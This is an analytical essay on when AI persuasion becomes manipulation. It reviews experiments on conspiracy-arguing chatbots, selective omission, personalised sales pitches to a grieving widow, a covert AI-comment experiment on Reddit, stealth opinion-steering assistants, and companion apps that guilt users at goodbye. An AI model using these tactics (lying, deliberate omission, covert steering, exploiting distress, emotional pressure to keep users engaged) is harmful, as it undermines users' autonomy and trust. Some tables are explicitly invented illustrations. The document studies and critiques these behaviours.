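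So people in these dialogues were responding to evidence, but they may not have been good at telling sound evidence from unsound. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,092 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a model that argued either for or against it. The model had almost no safeguards and was free to lie. Belief fell by 12.1 points among people who heard the case against the theory and rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for it. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger than the arguments against it, and considered the two versions of the model about equally unbiased.

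Because each side was assigned at random, both groups would on average have held about the same view if they had read all the evidence. At most one group can have moved towards that view. Yet both were exercising rational agency by drawing conclusions from what they took to be evidence, even though the model had given one group bad material.

True claims had some advantages. Belief moved at least 40 points in the model's direction for 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In a later study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The case for a conspiracy then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. The model remained about as good at arguing against conspiracies.

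This result also counts against the idea that people respond only to the number of claims. The instruction made the model much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracies, but the number of relevant, checkable claims per conversation, averaged over both sides, was about 12 with the instruction and 12.6 without it. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that inaccurate claims added nothing. The findings probably differ because most political issues have plenty of true considerations on both sides, so a model can argue either way without lying. Fact-checks rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, and a model that has to argue honestly for a falsehood soon has few true claims left to make.

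Even so, belief in these mostly false theories rose by 4.6 points when the model had to be accurate, and only 5.9% of its claims supporting them were clearly false. Those false claims may have caused the rise, or people may have drawn the wrong conclusion from true facts.

### When nobody argues back

People can hear good reasons and still not examine them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in arguing with it. Other participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than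 a person, often explaining that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance.

The model had the same instructions in both conditions, so the difference must come from what people believed about their partner. This makes it hard to conclude that a chatbot engaged people's reasoning just because its messages contained good arguments. Coders applying the reasons test would pass two transcripts with equally good arguments, even if only one of the users had tested those arguments against her own. The coders should therefore also count the objections that users raise.

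But people sometimes argue back only because they want to win. Someone who believes the other side can't be persuaded may stop defending her position and listen. Tomaino himself describes such people as more open to the opposing view, which isn't a failure of reason.

Researchers could vary the quality of the arguments to tell whether people are listening or have lowered their guard. This method comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that Hölbling and colleagues describe, in which people may change their minds by thinking about the arguments or by relying on cues, such as how credible the speaker seems. People are listening if believing that they are talking to an AI makes them more receptive to strong arguments but not to weak ones. If the belief makes them equally receptive to both, they have stopped checking whether the arguments are good.

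It is not clear that conversation persuades people by making them think harder. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages designed to make people think harder were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

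Models also present facts in friendly language. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts on a forum where people invite others to change their view. Nearly every reply contained an expression of trust, often the phrase in the title, whereas such expressions were uncommon in the human comments that had changed someone's mind. In 83% of comparisons, raters thought the model's reply was more likely than the human one to change the poster's view. Politeness isn't manipulation, and it may help people consider an unwelcome fact. But to attribute a change of mind to the facts, a researcher has to vary the politeness separately.

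### True facts, carefully chosen

Rand warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that such omissions can be manipulative even when the speaker is sincere and the conclusion is true. Suppose Anna wants to convince Bob of her strong pro-choice position on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably take as evidence against it, but she leaves them out because she thinks he would be wrong to take them that way.

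Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a conclusion.
2. She sincerely believes that the conclusion is true and justified.
3. She knows of something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

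Breakey gives three reasons why this wrongs Bob. Bob agreed to a discussion in which he would presumably want to hear everything he considers relevant, so he hasn't consented to Anna's method. She works around his reasoning when she could have told him the facts and explained why they don't matter. She also takes over his decision about what to believe, which weakens his claim to any choices he bases on it.

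Bob could do his own research, but Breakey argues that he has no reason to, because persuaders present themselves as well informed and frank. Breakey accepts that Bob benefits from ending up with a true belief, but points out that the belief is fragile. Bob may abandon it when he comes across the missing facts, and he may then stop trusting Anna.

The disagreement is sharpest where a true fact predictably misleads people. The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists should not be fully open about how science works. He says ordinary people have an idealised picture of it, so when they learn that researchers properly exclude some data sets, they wrongly begin to doubt conclusions such as global warming. Breakey objects that keeping this secret treats people's beliefs as tools. A speaker could instead mention the practice and explain it. A scientist with five minutes on the radio may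 not have time for that, and Breakey doesn't count it as manipulation when a speaker puts her most important points first because time is short. But a chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation could usually have included the explanation.

The second and fourth conditions are difficult to apply to a chatbot because they concern what a speaker believes and why the speaker leaves something out. A tester can instead measure what the model leaves out. In a separate conversation, she asks the same model for the most important facts against the conclusion, which shows that it can produce them. She then counts how often it mentions these facts when it is trying to persuade someone. If it lists a fact nearly every time she asks but hardly ever mentions it when persuading, the omission is systematic, whatever the model's intentions.

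The fifth condition excludes known advocates, such as lawyers and salespeople, because listeners expect them to give one side. It would also exclude the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A general assistant, however, is more like another of Breakey's examples, a best friend who sells cars, from whom a buyer might expect frank advice despite the job.

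A label saying "this chatbot supports the Harris campaign" might satisfy Breakey, because voters could then agree to hear one side and look elsewhere for the other. But the label may not reduce the chatbot's influence. In the *Just the facts* experiment, the dialogue still persuaded people who knew that the AI wanted to change their minds. They heard good evidence and had little reason to discount it, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with selected or false evidence.

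### Three versions of one conversation

A town is about to vote on a charge for driving into the centre. A resident rates her support at 40 out of 100 and asks a general-purpose chatbot about the charge. Her husband drives to the hospital for night shifts, and night workers aren't exempt. In the balanced version, the chatbot describes the expected benefits for air quality and bus times and mentions that night workers aren't exempt. In the one-sided version, everything it tells her is true, but it leaves out the lack of an exemption. In the dense version, it makes 25 claims for the charge, seven of them false. Her support rises in all three versions.

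| Test | Accurate and balanced | Accurate and one-sided | Dense and partly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Passes unless it overshoots | Depends on how far it moves her | Depends on how far it moves her; fails on the false details |
| History | Passes | Fails if she rejects her new view on learning of the omission | Probably fails |
| Relationship | Depends on how it handles questions | Passes if it gives the other side when asked | Fails if it answers objections with more claims |
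| Reasons | Passes | Fails because of the omission | Fails if the false claims changed her mind |

The endorsement test compares her new view with the one she would hold in semi-ideal conditions. Suppose that view would be 48. By Tarsney's subtraction rule, a message misleads her if it takes her above 56, because she would then be farther from 48 than she was at her starting point of 40. A one-sided message passes if it moves her to 55 and fails if it moves her to 58. The same limit applies to the dense version, so a chatbot could tell her seven falsehoods and still pass on the main question. It would fail on the narrower questions the falsehoods are about, such as what happened to shops in other cities.

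This test can also classify an argument as deceptive when its conclusion is right, since people may reason badly even in semi-ideal conditions. If Bob would still misread the facts about fetal development after careful reflection, Anna's omission moves him away from the view he would endorse in those conditions, so her argument is deceptive by Tarsney's definition. Her argument passes the test if reflection would lead him to see that the facts don't matter.

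For the history test, the tester tells the resident that the chatbot left out the exemption, and asks whether she still holds her new view. Her answer may depend on who ran the chatbot. She has more reason to feel misled if she thought it was neutral than if it disclosed that it belonged to the campaign for the charge, in which case she could have guessed most of what the tester tells her. This agrees with Breakey's fifth condition. In the dense version, the tester would also tell her about the seven falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' corrections lowered belief below its starting point. This suggests that most people would give up a view formed this way, though those corrections also supplied evidence against it.

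The relationship test requires more evidence than the chatbot's claims, so the tester would also ask it for the best argument against the charge and see whether it mentions night workers. Tomaino's experiments suggest that the tester should also record how often users challenge the chatbot, because even one that answers every challenge honestly protects its users only if they challenge it.

Each appeal in the one-sided version passes the reasons test. The conversation as a whole fails only because coders also list what a well-informed friend would have mentioned, and a friend who knew about the husband's job would have mentioned the exemption. The same omission might not matter to a neighbour who doesn't drive, so whether the same words pass can depend on who hears them.

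An experiment can show whether the seven falsehoods in the dense version mattered by giving some residents only the 18 true claims. Another group could hear 25 true but irrelevant claims, such as the make of the cameras and the zone's area. If this group's support for the charge rises as much as it does with the dense version, the sheer number of claims changed people's minds, and nobody could reasonably say that the chatbot had persuaded them with reasons.

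### Putting the missing facts back

Breakey's prediction that such beliefs are fragile is open to experiment. Researchers could have residents who start at 40 talk to the one-sided chatbot, then show them what it omitted and ask again. A second group would get all the same facts in one balanced conversation. The following results are invented:

- After the one-sided conversation, average support is 58.
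- After these residents read the omitted facts, it is 52.
- In the group that got everything together, it is 48.

The one-sided chatbot raised support by 18 points. The evidence as a whole supports 8 of these, since support also rose by 8 points among people who had full information from the start (48 − 40). Another 6 disappear when people learn the missing facts (58 − 52). The remaining 4 persist even though people now know everything the balanced group knows (52 − 48). These 4 points are the most troubling, because no difference in the facts explains them. People may have become attached to their first conclusion, or read the missing facts less carefully because they had already made up their minds.

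If the researchers reported only that two-thirds of the change survived (12 of 18 points), they would credit the evidence with 4 points that come from hearing one side first. They should also reverse the order for some people, giving them the facts against the charge before the case for it, and ask everyone for their ratings again a month later. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 600 people in each group, a small experiment compared with Hackenburg and colleagues'.

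Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' correction rebutted false claims. A chatbot that tells the truth selectively makes no false claims to rebut, so a correction has to supply the information it left out.

If nearly all of the change disappeared in such an experiment, the chatbot's true facts would have worked much like a lie. If nearly all of it remained, and the balanced group ended up with the same views, the omission would have made almost no difference to what people believed. The chatbot would then pass the endorsement test. Breakey could still object that the residents were entitled to hear about the exemption and decide for themselves that it didn't matter.

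## When is personalized persuasion manipulative?

The resident in the town with the driving charge had reason to care about night workers because her husband drove to night shifts. A chatbot that knew about his job could have told her at once that night workers weren't exempt, or it could have deliberately left that out. Either way, it would be personalizing its message, which means fitting the message to what the chatbot knows or infers about the recipient.

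Good teachers personalize their lessons. A maths teacher finds out which step of long division a pupil has misunderstood, and may explain it with football scores if the pupil likes football. Her pupils would learn less if she gave them all the same lesson. Personalization therefore can't by itself make persuasion manipulative, so a tester has to ask which facts about a person a system uses to adapt its message, and for what purpose.

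Suppose a woman whose husband died last month asks her bank's chatbot what to do with £60,000 of life insurance money. The bank earns more if she buys one of its own funds.

| What the chatbot fits its answer to | What a good adviser would do | What a manipulator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Her question: can she get at the money quickly? | Compare how soon she could withdraw it from each account | Turn the question into one about the bank's fund |
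| Her knowledge: she has never invested | Explain fees before recommending anything | Leave out the fees, since she won't know to ask |
| Her values: she supports a wildlife charity | Say which funds exclude oil companies | Call an ordinary fund "a gift to nature" |
| Her demographic group: she is 74 | Ask whether she may need money for care | Show her only the product that sells best to people in their seventies |
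| Her personality: she hates to disappoint people | Tell her that nobody will mind if she says no | Say that it has worked hard on her plan |
| Her momentary state: she is grieving and can't sleep | Suggest that she wait a few months | Urge her to settle it tonight |

Each row shows two ways of using the same fact about her. A rule that stopped the chatbot from taking her grief into account would also stop it from suggesting that she wait. A good adviser uses the fact to work out what would suit her or what she needs in order to decide, while a manipulator uses it to work out what will get her to buy.

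### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Researchers have reported that personalization makes AI persuasion much stronger, slightly stronger or no stronger, depending on the study. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what data each model had and what the researchers compared it with.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) contributed much to the early enthusiasm with *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had early versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with a particular personality trait, moral outlook or way of pursuing goals. Their studies involved no real purchases, and most compared a message that matched the reader with one that didn't. For example, extraverts tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts to one written for introverts. Only the last study, with 297 people, compared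 personalized advertisements with generic ones. Personalization raised the amount people said they would pay for a weekend in Rome by $117, but it made no clear difference for a pair of trainers.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with people who debated an uninformed human, those who debated GPT-4 with the six facts had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side. But that comparison changes both the debater and the access to personal data. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the two results (1.81 / 1.22) suggests that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about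 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%. The article originally called this difference statistically significant, but the team later attributed that to a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the personal data helped GPT-4.

In large UK experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it. The other two added nine demographic and political facts. One used all this information to train the persuasive model, and the other used it to train a second model that picked the most promising reply. An average conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

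This result is within the wide range consistent with Salvi and colleagues' data, so the two experiments don't really conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what a profile adds to a conversation that is already personal. Participants who talked to the "non-personalized" model still told it what they thought, and it could answer their questions and objections. The result therefore doesn't show that responding to the individual is useless.

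Matz and colleagues acknowledge that their matching effects may also arise partly because a bad match makes a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalized, generic and falsely personalized appeals for donations. The falsely personalized appeals, written for somebody unlike the reader, did worst in both of its studies, whereas the personalized ones beat the generic ones in only one. An experiment that compares a good match with a bad one could therefore find a large effect even if a generic message would have worked as well as the good match.

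Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz offer another explanation for weak results, described in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They argue that fitting an argument to people's age or party shouldn't help persuade them if they give those traits no weight when they think about the issue, and that researchers should use personality or moral values instead. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their own null result for demographic tailoring may be a lower bound. But richer profiles have not yet proved very informative. *The Hidden Puppet Master* had four models predict how far people's beliefs would move in a conversation. Adding each person's demographics, personality, moral values and life goals clearly improved only one model's predictions, and their correlation with the real changes rose only from 0.38 to 0.42.

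It is more useful to ask which personal data help persuade, and with whom, than to ask whether personalization works. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the second question may be the wrong one. A system with personal data can always use the generic message instead, so it should never do worse if it uses the data well.

### Reading the body

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the last row of the table. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In some conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, and instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point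 scale when it had the data. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 53% of the conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

The researchers then told participants that the chatbot could read their signals. The difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, but they found no clear evidence that the effect on opinions shrank too. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice might explain the change in ratings.

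These effects are far larger than those of demographic profiles, but a sample of 24 people is too small to be conclusive. The model was instructed to adapt only when it had the data, so the instructions might have made part of the difference. The experiment also does not show that the model exploited anyone's weakness, because heart rate and pupil size may reflect interest as well as distress. With the data, the model asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which could have made it sound more confident. Researchers could check whether the data helped by giving the model another person's signals with the same instructions. If it persuaded people just as well, their own signals would have provided no useful information about them.

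### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters award a "delta" when a comment changes or seriously challenges their view. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

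The accounts also had invented identities. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* lists a male rape victim who played down his assault, a domestic violence counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate bot searched users' profiles so that these accounts could tailor their replies.

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* states in its headline that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But the researchers decided not to publish their results after the protests, so outsiders can't properly check this or tell how much the tailoring and the invented identities contributed to any difference.

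People on this forum want others to argue with them, and the AI accounts did. But the moderators objected that people don't visit the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). They added that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

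The objection to being experimented on would hold even if the comments had persuaded nobody, so it doesn't show that they were manipulative. The objection to the hidden source is more relevant. A contradiction in someone's post is there no matter who points it out, but a counsellor's description of what she has seen at work is evidence only if she exists. Coders applying the reasons test would therefore pass a comment that points out a contradiction and fail one that relies on an invented counsellor's experience. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, researchers checked the comments for harmful content before posting them, but a comment could pass that check and still rely on an invented counsellor.

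The history test could count against both comments. A poster might accept that his argument contained a contradiction and still mind that a bot had read years of his posts to find the best way to approach him. To apply the test, the researchers could have shown each poster who awarded a delta what the system had inferred about him, then asked whether he wanted to withdraw the delta.

### Values, knowledge and vulnerability

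When the bank's chatbot tells the widow which funds exclude oil companies, it fits its advice to her values. The advice passes the reasons test because the information bears on her own aims. It will usually pass the endorsement test too, unless the funds are so expensive that she would reject them on reflection. Whether it passes the history test depends on how the bank learned about her values. She may be happy that it remembered what she told it but unhappy that it searched her card payments for donations. To pass the relationship test, the chatbot must let her correct its view of her values, for example by saying that she gives to a charity only because her sister works there.

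Calling an ordinary fund "a gift to nature" fails the reasons test because it gives her no reason to buy. Many real cases are less clear. Matz and colleagues had a model write speeches on climate change for people with different values. The speech for people who value loyalty was about protecting their communities, and the speech for people who value fairness was about the harm to the poor. Both describe real considerations, so a politician could honestly send each speech to the people it suits. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar observe that someone might resist an advertisement if she knew others were seeing a quite different one for the same product, especially if the two conflicted. A tester can check for this by showing people the versions written for others and asking whether they change their minds.

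Fitting a message to someone's knowledge usually does best on all four tests. An explanation that fills a gap moves the widow towards the view she would hold with full information, and few people resent a clear explanation when they learn why they got it. But the bank can also use a record of what she doesn't know to decide what to leave out. A tester can check for this by presenting the chatbot with two customers who differ only in experience. If it mentions a 1.5% annual fee to the experienced investor but not to the beginner, it is using the beginner's ignorance against them, even if everything it says is true.

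The theories disagree more sharply about vulnerability. Urging the widow to decide tonight fails the reasons test, because her sleeplessness is no reason to hurry. It also fails the relationship test if it makes refusing harder, and she would probably repudiate the purchase if she learned that the chatbot had deliberately timed its appeal. Urging her may still pass the endorsement test if the fund is decent and she would have bought it anyway. Suggesting that she wait should pass all four tests. Xu and colleagues' proposal that chatbots protect people in vulnerable situations even requires a chatbot to notice that she is in one.

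A bank could defend its use of profiles by saying that they help it find the customers a fund suits. That claim is open to experiment. Suppose half of its customers would endorse buying the fund with full information and half wouldn't, and that a chatbot without profiles sells it to 40% of each half. These results are invented:

| | Customers the fund suits who buy it | Customers it doesn't suit who buy it | All customers who buy it |
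|---|---|---|---|
| No profiles | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Profiles used to advise | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Profiles used to find weak moments | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both uses of the profiles produce the same improvement among customers the fund suits, so a tester can tell the two uses apart only by also looking at the other customers. The difference among those customers also shows why the bank's incentives matter, because training the chatbot to maximise sales will favour the last row.

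### The message or the power behind it

The tests so far assess a tailored message by its effect on one person. Benn and Lazar think such tests miss much of what is wrong with "automated influence", their term for using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with attempts to shape their behaviour. They wrote mainly about advertising, search and news feeds, but their argument also applies to chatbots that use personal profiles.

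They accept that some of this influence manipulates individuals. In their view, an influence is manipulative if it undermines someone's ability to choose what advances her goals, for instance by preying on her emotions or a passing whim, whether or not she notices. But they think the wrong is more serious when the attempt is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a much worse choice. Most targeted advertising has a tiny chance of changing what any one person does, and usually little is at stake. That is plausible for trainers, but less reassuring for the widow, who could lose a large part of £60,000.

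Benn and Lazar are more concerned about what they call stochastic manipulation, which is unlikely to sway any particular person but reliably sways a population. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election, so a few people could gain the power to steer the result even if no individual voter had a serious complaint. Benn and Lazar add that merely believing others are controlled by someone else damages democracy, because people can't debate in good faith with those they think are being controlled. The Reddit experiment could do similar damage on a small scale if users now wonder whether the next counsellor is real.

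Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much of this power a chatbot's owner might have. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 people use it. For eight weeks, it argued against the position on universal basic income of each user in one group whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation with other users moved them by 0.36. The main obstacle was a lack of openings. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

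If people had been voting on a basic income, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That hardly matters for any one user, but in an electorate of 10 million it would move 100,000 votes from one side to the other, changing the margin by 200,000. However, the true effect might be zero, and the assistant's owner could shift that many votes only if nearly everyone used it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted a large effect would have to persuade people openly, which regulators could detect more easily.

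Newspaper owners have long had this sort of power without knowing anything about their individual readers. If profiles add less than half a point to the effect of a political conversation, the power of present systems also seems to come largely from reach rather than profiling. But private tailoring can escape objections that a newspaper would face. Everyone can read an editorial and reply to it, while a campaign can promise lower taxes to some voters and better-funded hospitals to others without either group seeing what the other was told.

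Researchers could test how much of a campaign's influence depends on flaws in its messages by randomly assigning people to see either the original tailored messages or corrected versions. The corrected versions would remove every falsehood, irrelevant appeal and attempt to exploit people when they are vulnerable, and add important information the originals left out. A regulator could concentrate on the messages if these corrections eliminated most of the effect. If most of the effect remained and consistently favoured the system's owner, any remaining complaint would be about the owner's power.

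A second experiment could test whether profiling adds to that power. Some towns would receive one honest message for everybody, some honest messages tailored in private, and some the same tailored messages with a public archive of every version. If tailoring gave the campaign an advantage only where there was no archive, that advantage would have come from avoiding scrutiny, and publishing the messages would remove it. If tailoring made no difference anywhere, Benn and Lazar's worry would apply to any company whose assistant reaches enough people, whether or not it keeps profiles.

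Neither experiment can settle whether it is wrong for one company to hold such power even if it never misleads anyone. Benn and Lazar think it is wrong because nobody authorized the company to use that power, and they doubt that individual users can do so by clicking "agree". They are just as wary of giving the same power to governments. The widow can refuse her bank's fund and move her money elsewhere, but she has to live with the result of an election in which an assistant has influenced her neighbours.

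## Can one conversation be judged apart from the relationship?

The widow had one decision to make, and a tester could read everything the bank's chatbot told her about it. Other people consult one assistant every day for months. Suppose a man starts caring for his elderly mother and asks an assistant several questions a day, such as whether her cough needs a doctor or how to answer an angry message from his sister. The answers are accurate and balanced, he would endorse each of them on reflection, and the company has no hidden aim. A year later the service goes down for a day, his mother starts coughing, and he doesn't know what to do.

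Unlike the other theories, relational theories allow that a series of exchanges, each acceptable on its own, can leave a person less able to judge for himself. Xu and colleagues think the harm done by caring chatbots rarely comes from any one response. They argue that a chatbot that replies "I understand, and I am here" can do the same damage as one that replies "That sounds difficult; here are some options" if both are available without limit.

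A defender of the other tests could apply them to the whole year. But the endorsement and history tests depend on the man's own judgment, which the assistant may have worn down. The assistant would pass the reasons test, because it gave him good reasons all year. Oshana could object to the terms of such a relationship before it harmed anyone, but the claim that it erodes judgment is causal and needs evidence.

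### Pressure at the goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user and exchanging four pairs of messages before each goodbye. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics:

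- complaining that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- suggesting that leaving will hurt the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer questions
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint.

They agreed on nearly every reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing companion called Flourish, never used any.

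To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. Participants could then keep chatting or press a button to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and its reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
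|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| The user is leaving too early | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| It exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint worked by making people curious, and some of the other replies provoked angry answers. Among people who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving, many politely. The most effective tactic did not make people want to quit the app more, so a company that watched only for complaints would have no reason to drop it.

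This is good evidence of manipulation but weak evidence for the relational claim. A tester can find all six tactics in a single transcript, and can tell that "I exist solely for you" fails the reasons test without knowing anything about the relationship. De Freitas and colleagues also found that the hint worked equally well on people who had talked for 5 minutes and people who had talked for 15. Guilt explained none of the extra time, which is unsurprising among strangers. It might matter more after a year with the same companion, but the experiments ended with the conversation, so they can't show whether anyone came back more often.

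### Trials of daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned the form of conversation (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and the topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). The 981 people who finished reported their loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

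People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused the difference. The assigned conditions had small and sometimes surprising effects. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less dependent than people who typed, and people given personal topics were less dependent but lonelier than those who chose their own.

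Even these comparisons are hard to interpret. People who used the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. Ten minutes a day is therefore more unusual for someone who types, and may reflect a strong attachment to the chatbot. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time can make typing look worse than it is. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both declines.

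Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, add that 2,539 people had joined the trial, so 61% did not complete it. They also followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months, using software to detect emotional signals such as pet names and requests for support. These signals stayed level or became rarer for most users but increased steadily for a small minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the increase.

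*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison group, which the OpenAI trial lacked. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it is evidence against a large effect within three weeks but not against a small or slow one.

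Other trials suggest that people act on what chatbots advise. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that neither this study nor another long trial found a lasting benefit to wellbeing. However, following advice doesn't show that someone has stopped thinking. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

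Emotional dependence is also different from poor judgment. The caring son might feel no attachment to his assistant and still be unable to decide what to do about a cough without it. Someone who adores her companion may run the rest of her life very well. One experiment bears more directly on the relational claim because it measured unaided performance, finding that people kept misclassifying medical images after they lost access to a biased AI system. But the system's advice was bad, so a tester could have found the fault in single exchanges.

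### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it distorts any of these. Their example is a plan to clear a forest. An assistant might convince someone that the forest is only scrubland, press her to rank economic needs above nature when she doesn't really see it that way, or draft a public comment in her name that misstates her position.

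A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. The potential was severe for values if the user systematically handed over moral judgments, and for actions if the user systematically handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Severe potential was most common for beliefs, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

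They less often found signs that a distortion had actually occurred, in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These figures are probably underestimates, because they leave out anyone whose regret came later. The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that leaves room for many disagreements between "moderate" and "severe".

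Users rated conversations with this potential favourably, but they gave much lower ratings than average to those in which they had acted against their values. Conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs still received higher ratings than average. Ratings can therefore reveal a harm that the user has noticed, but the relational claim concerns people who may be losing the ability to notice.

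A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people are affected. Suppose every user has 1,000 conversations a year. If severe cases of distortion fell on users at random, 53% of users would have at least one (1 − 0.99924¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.53). If they were concentrated in as few users as possible, about 1 user in 1,300 would have one in every conversation, and the rest would have none. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which is closer to the truth, because they analysed each conversation in isolation.

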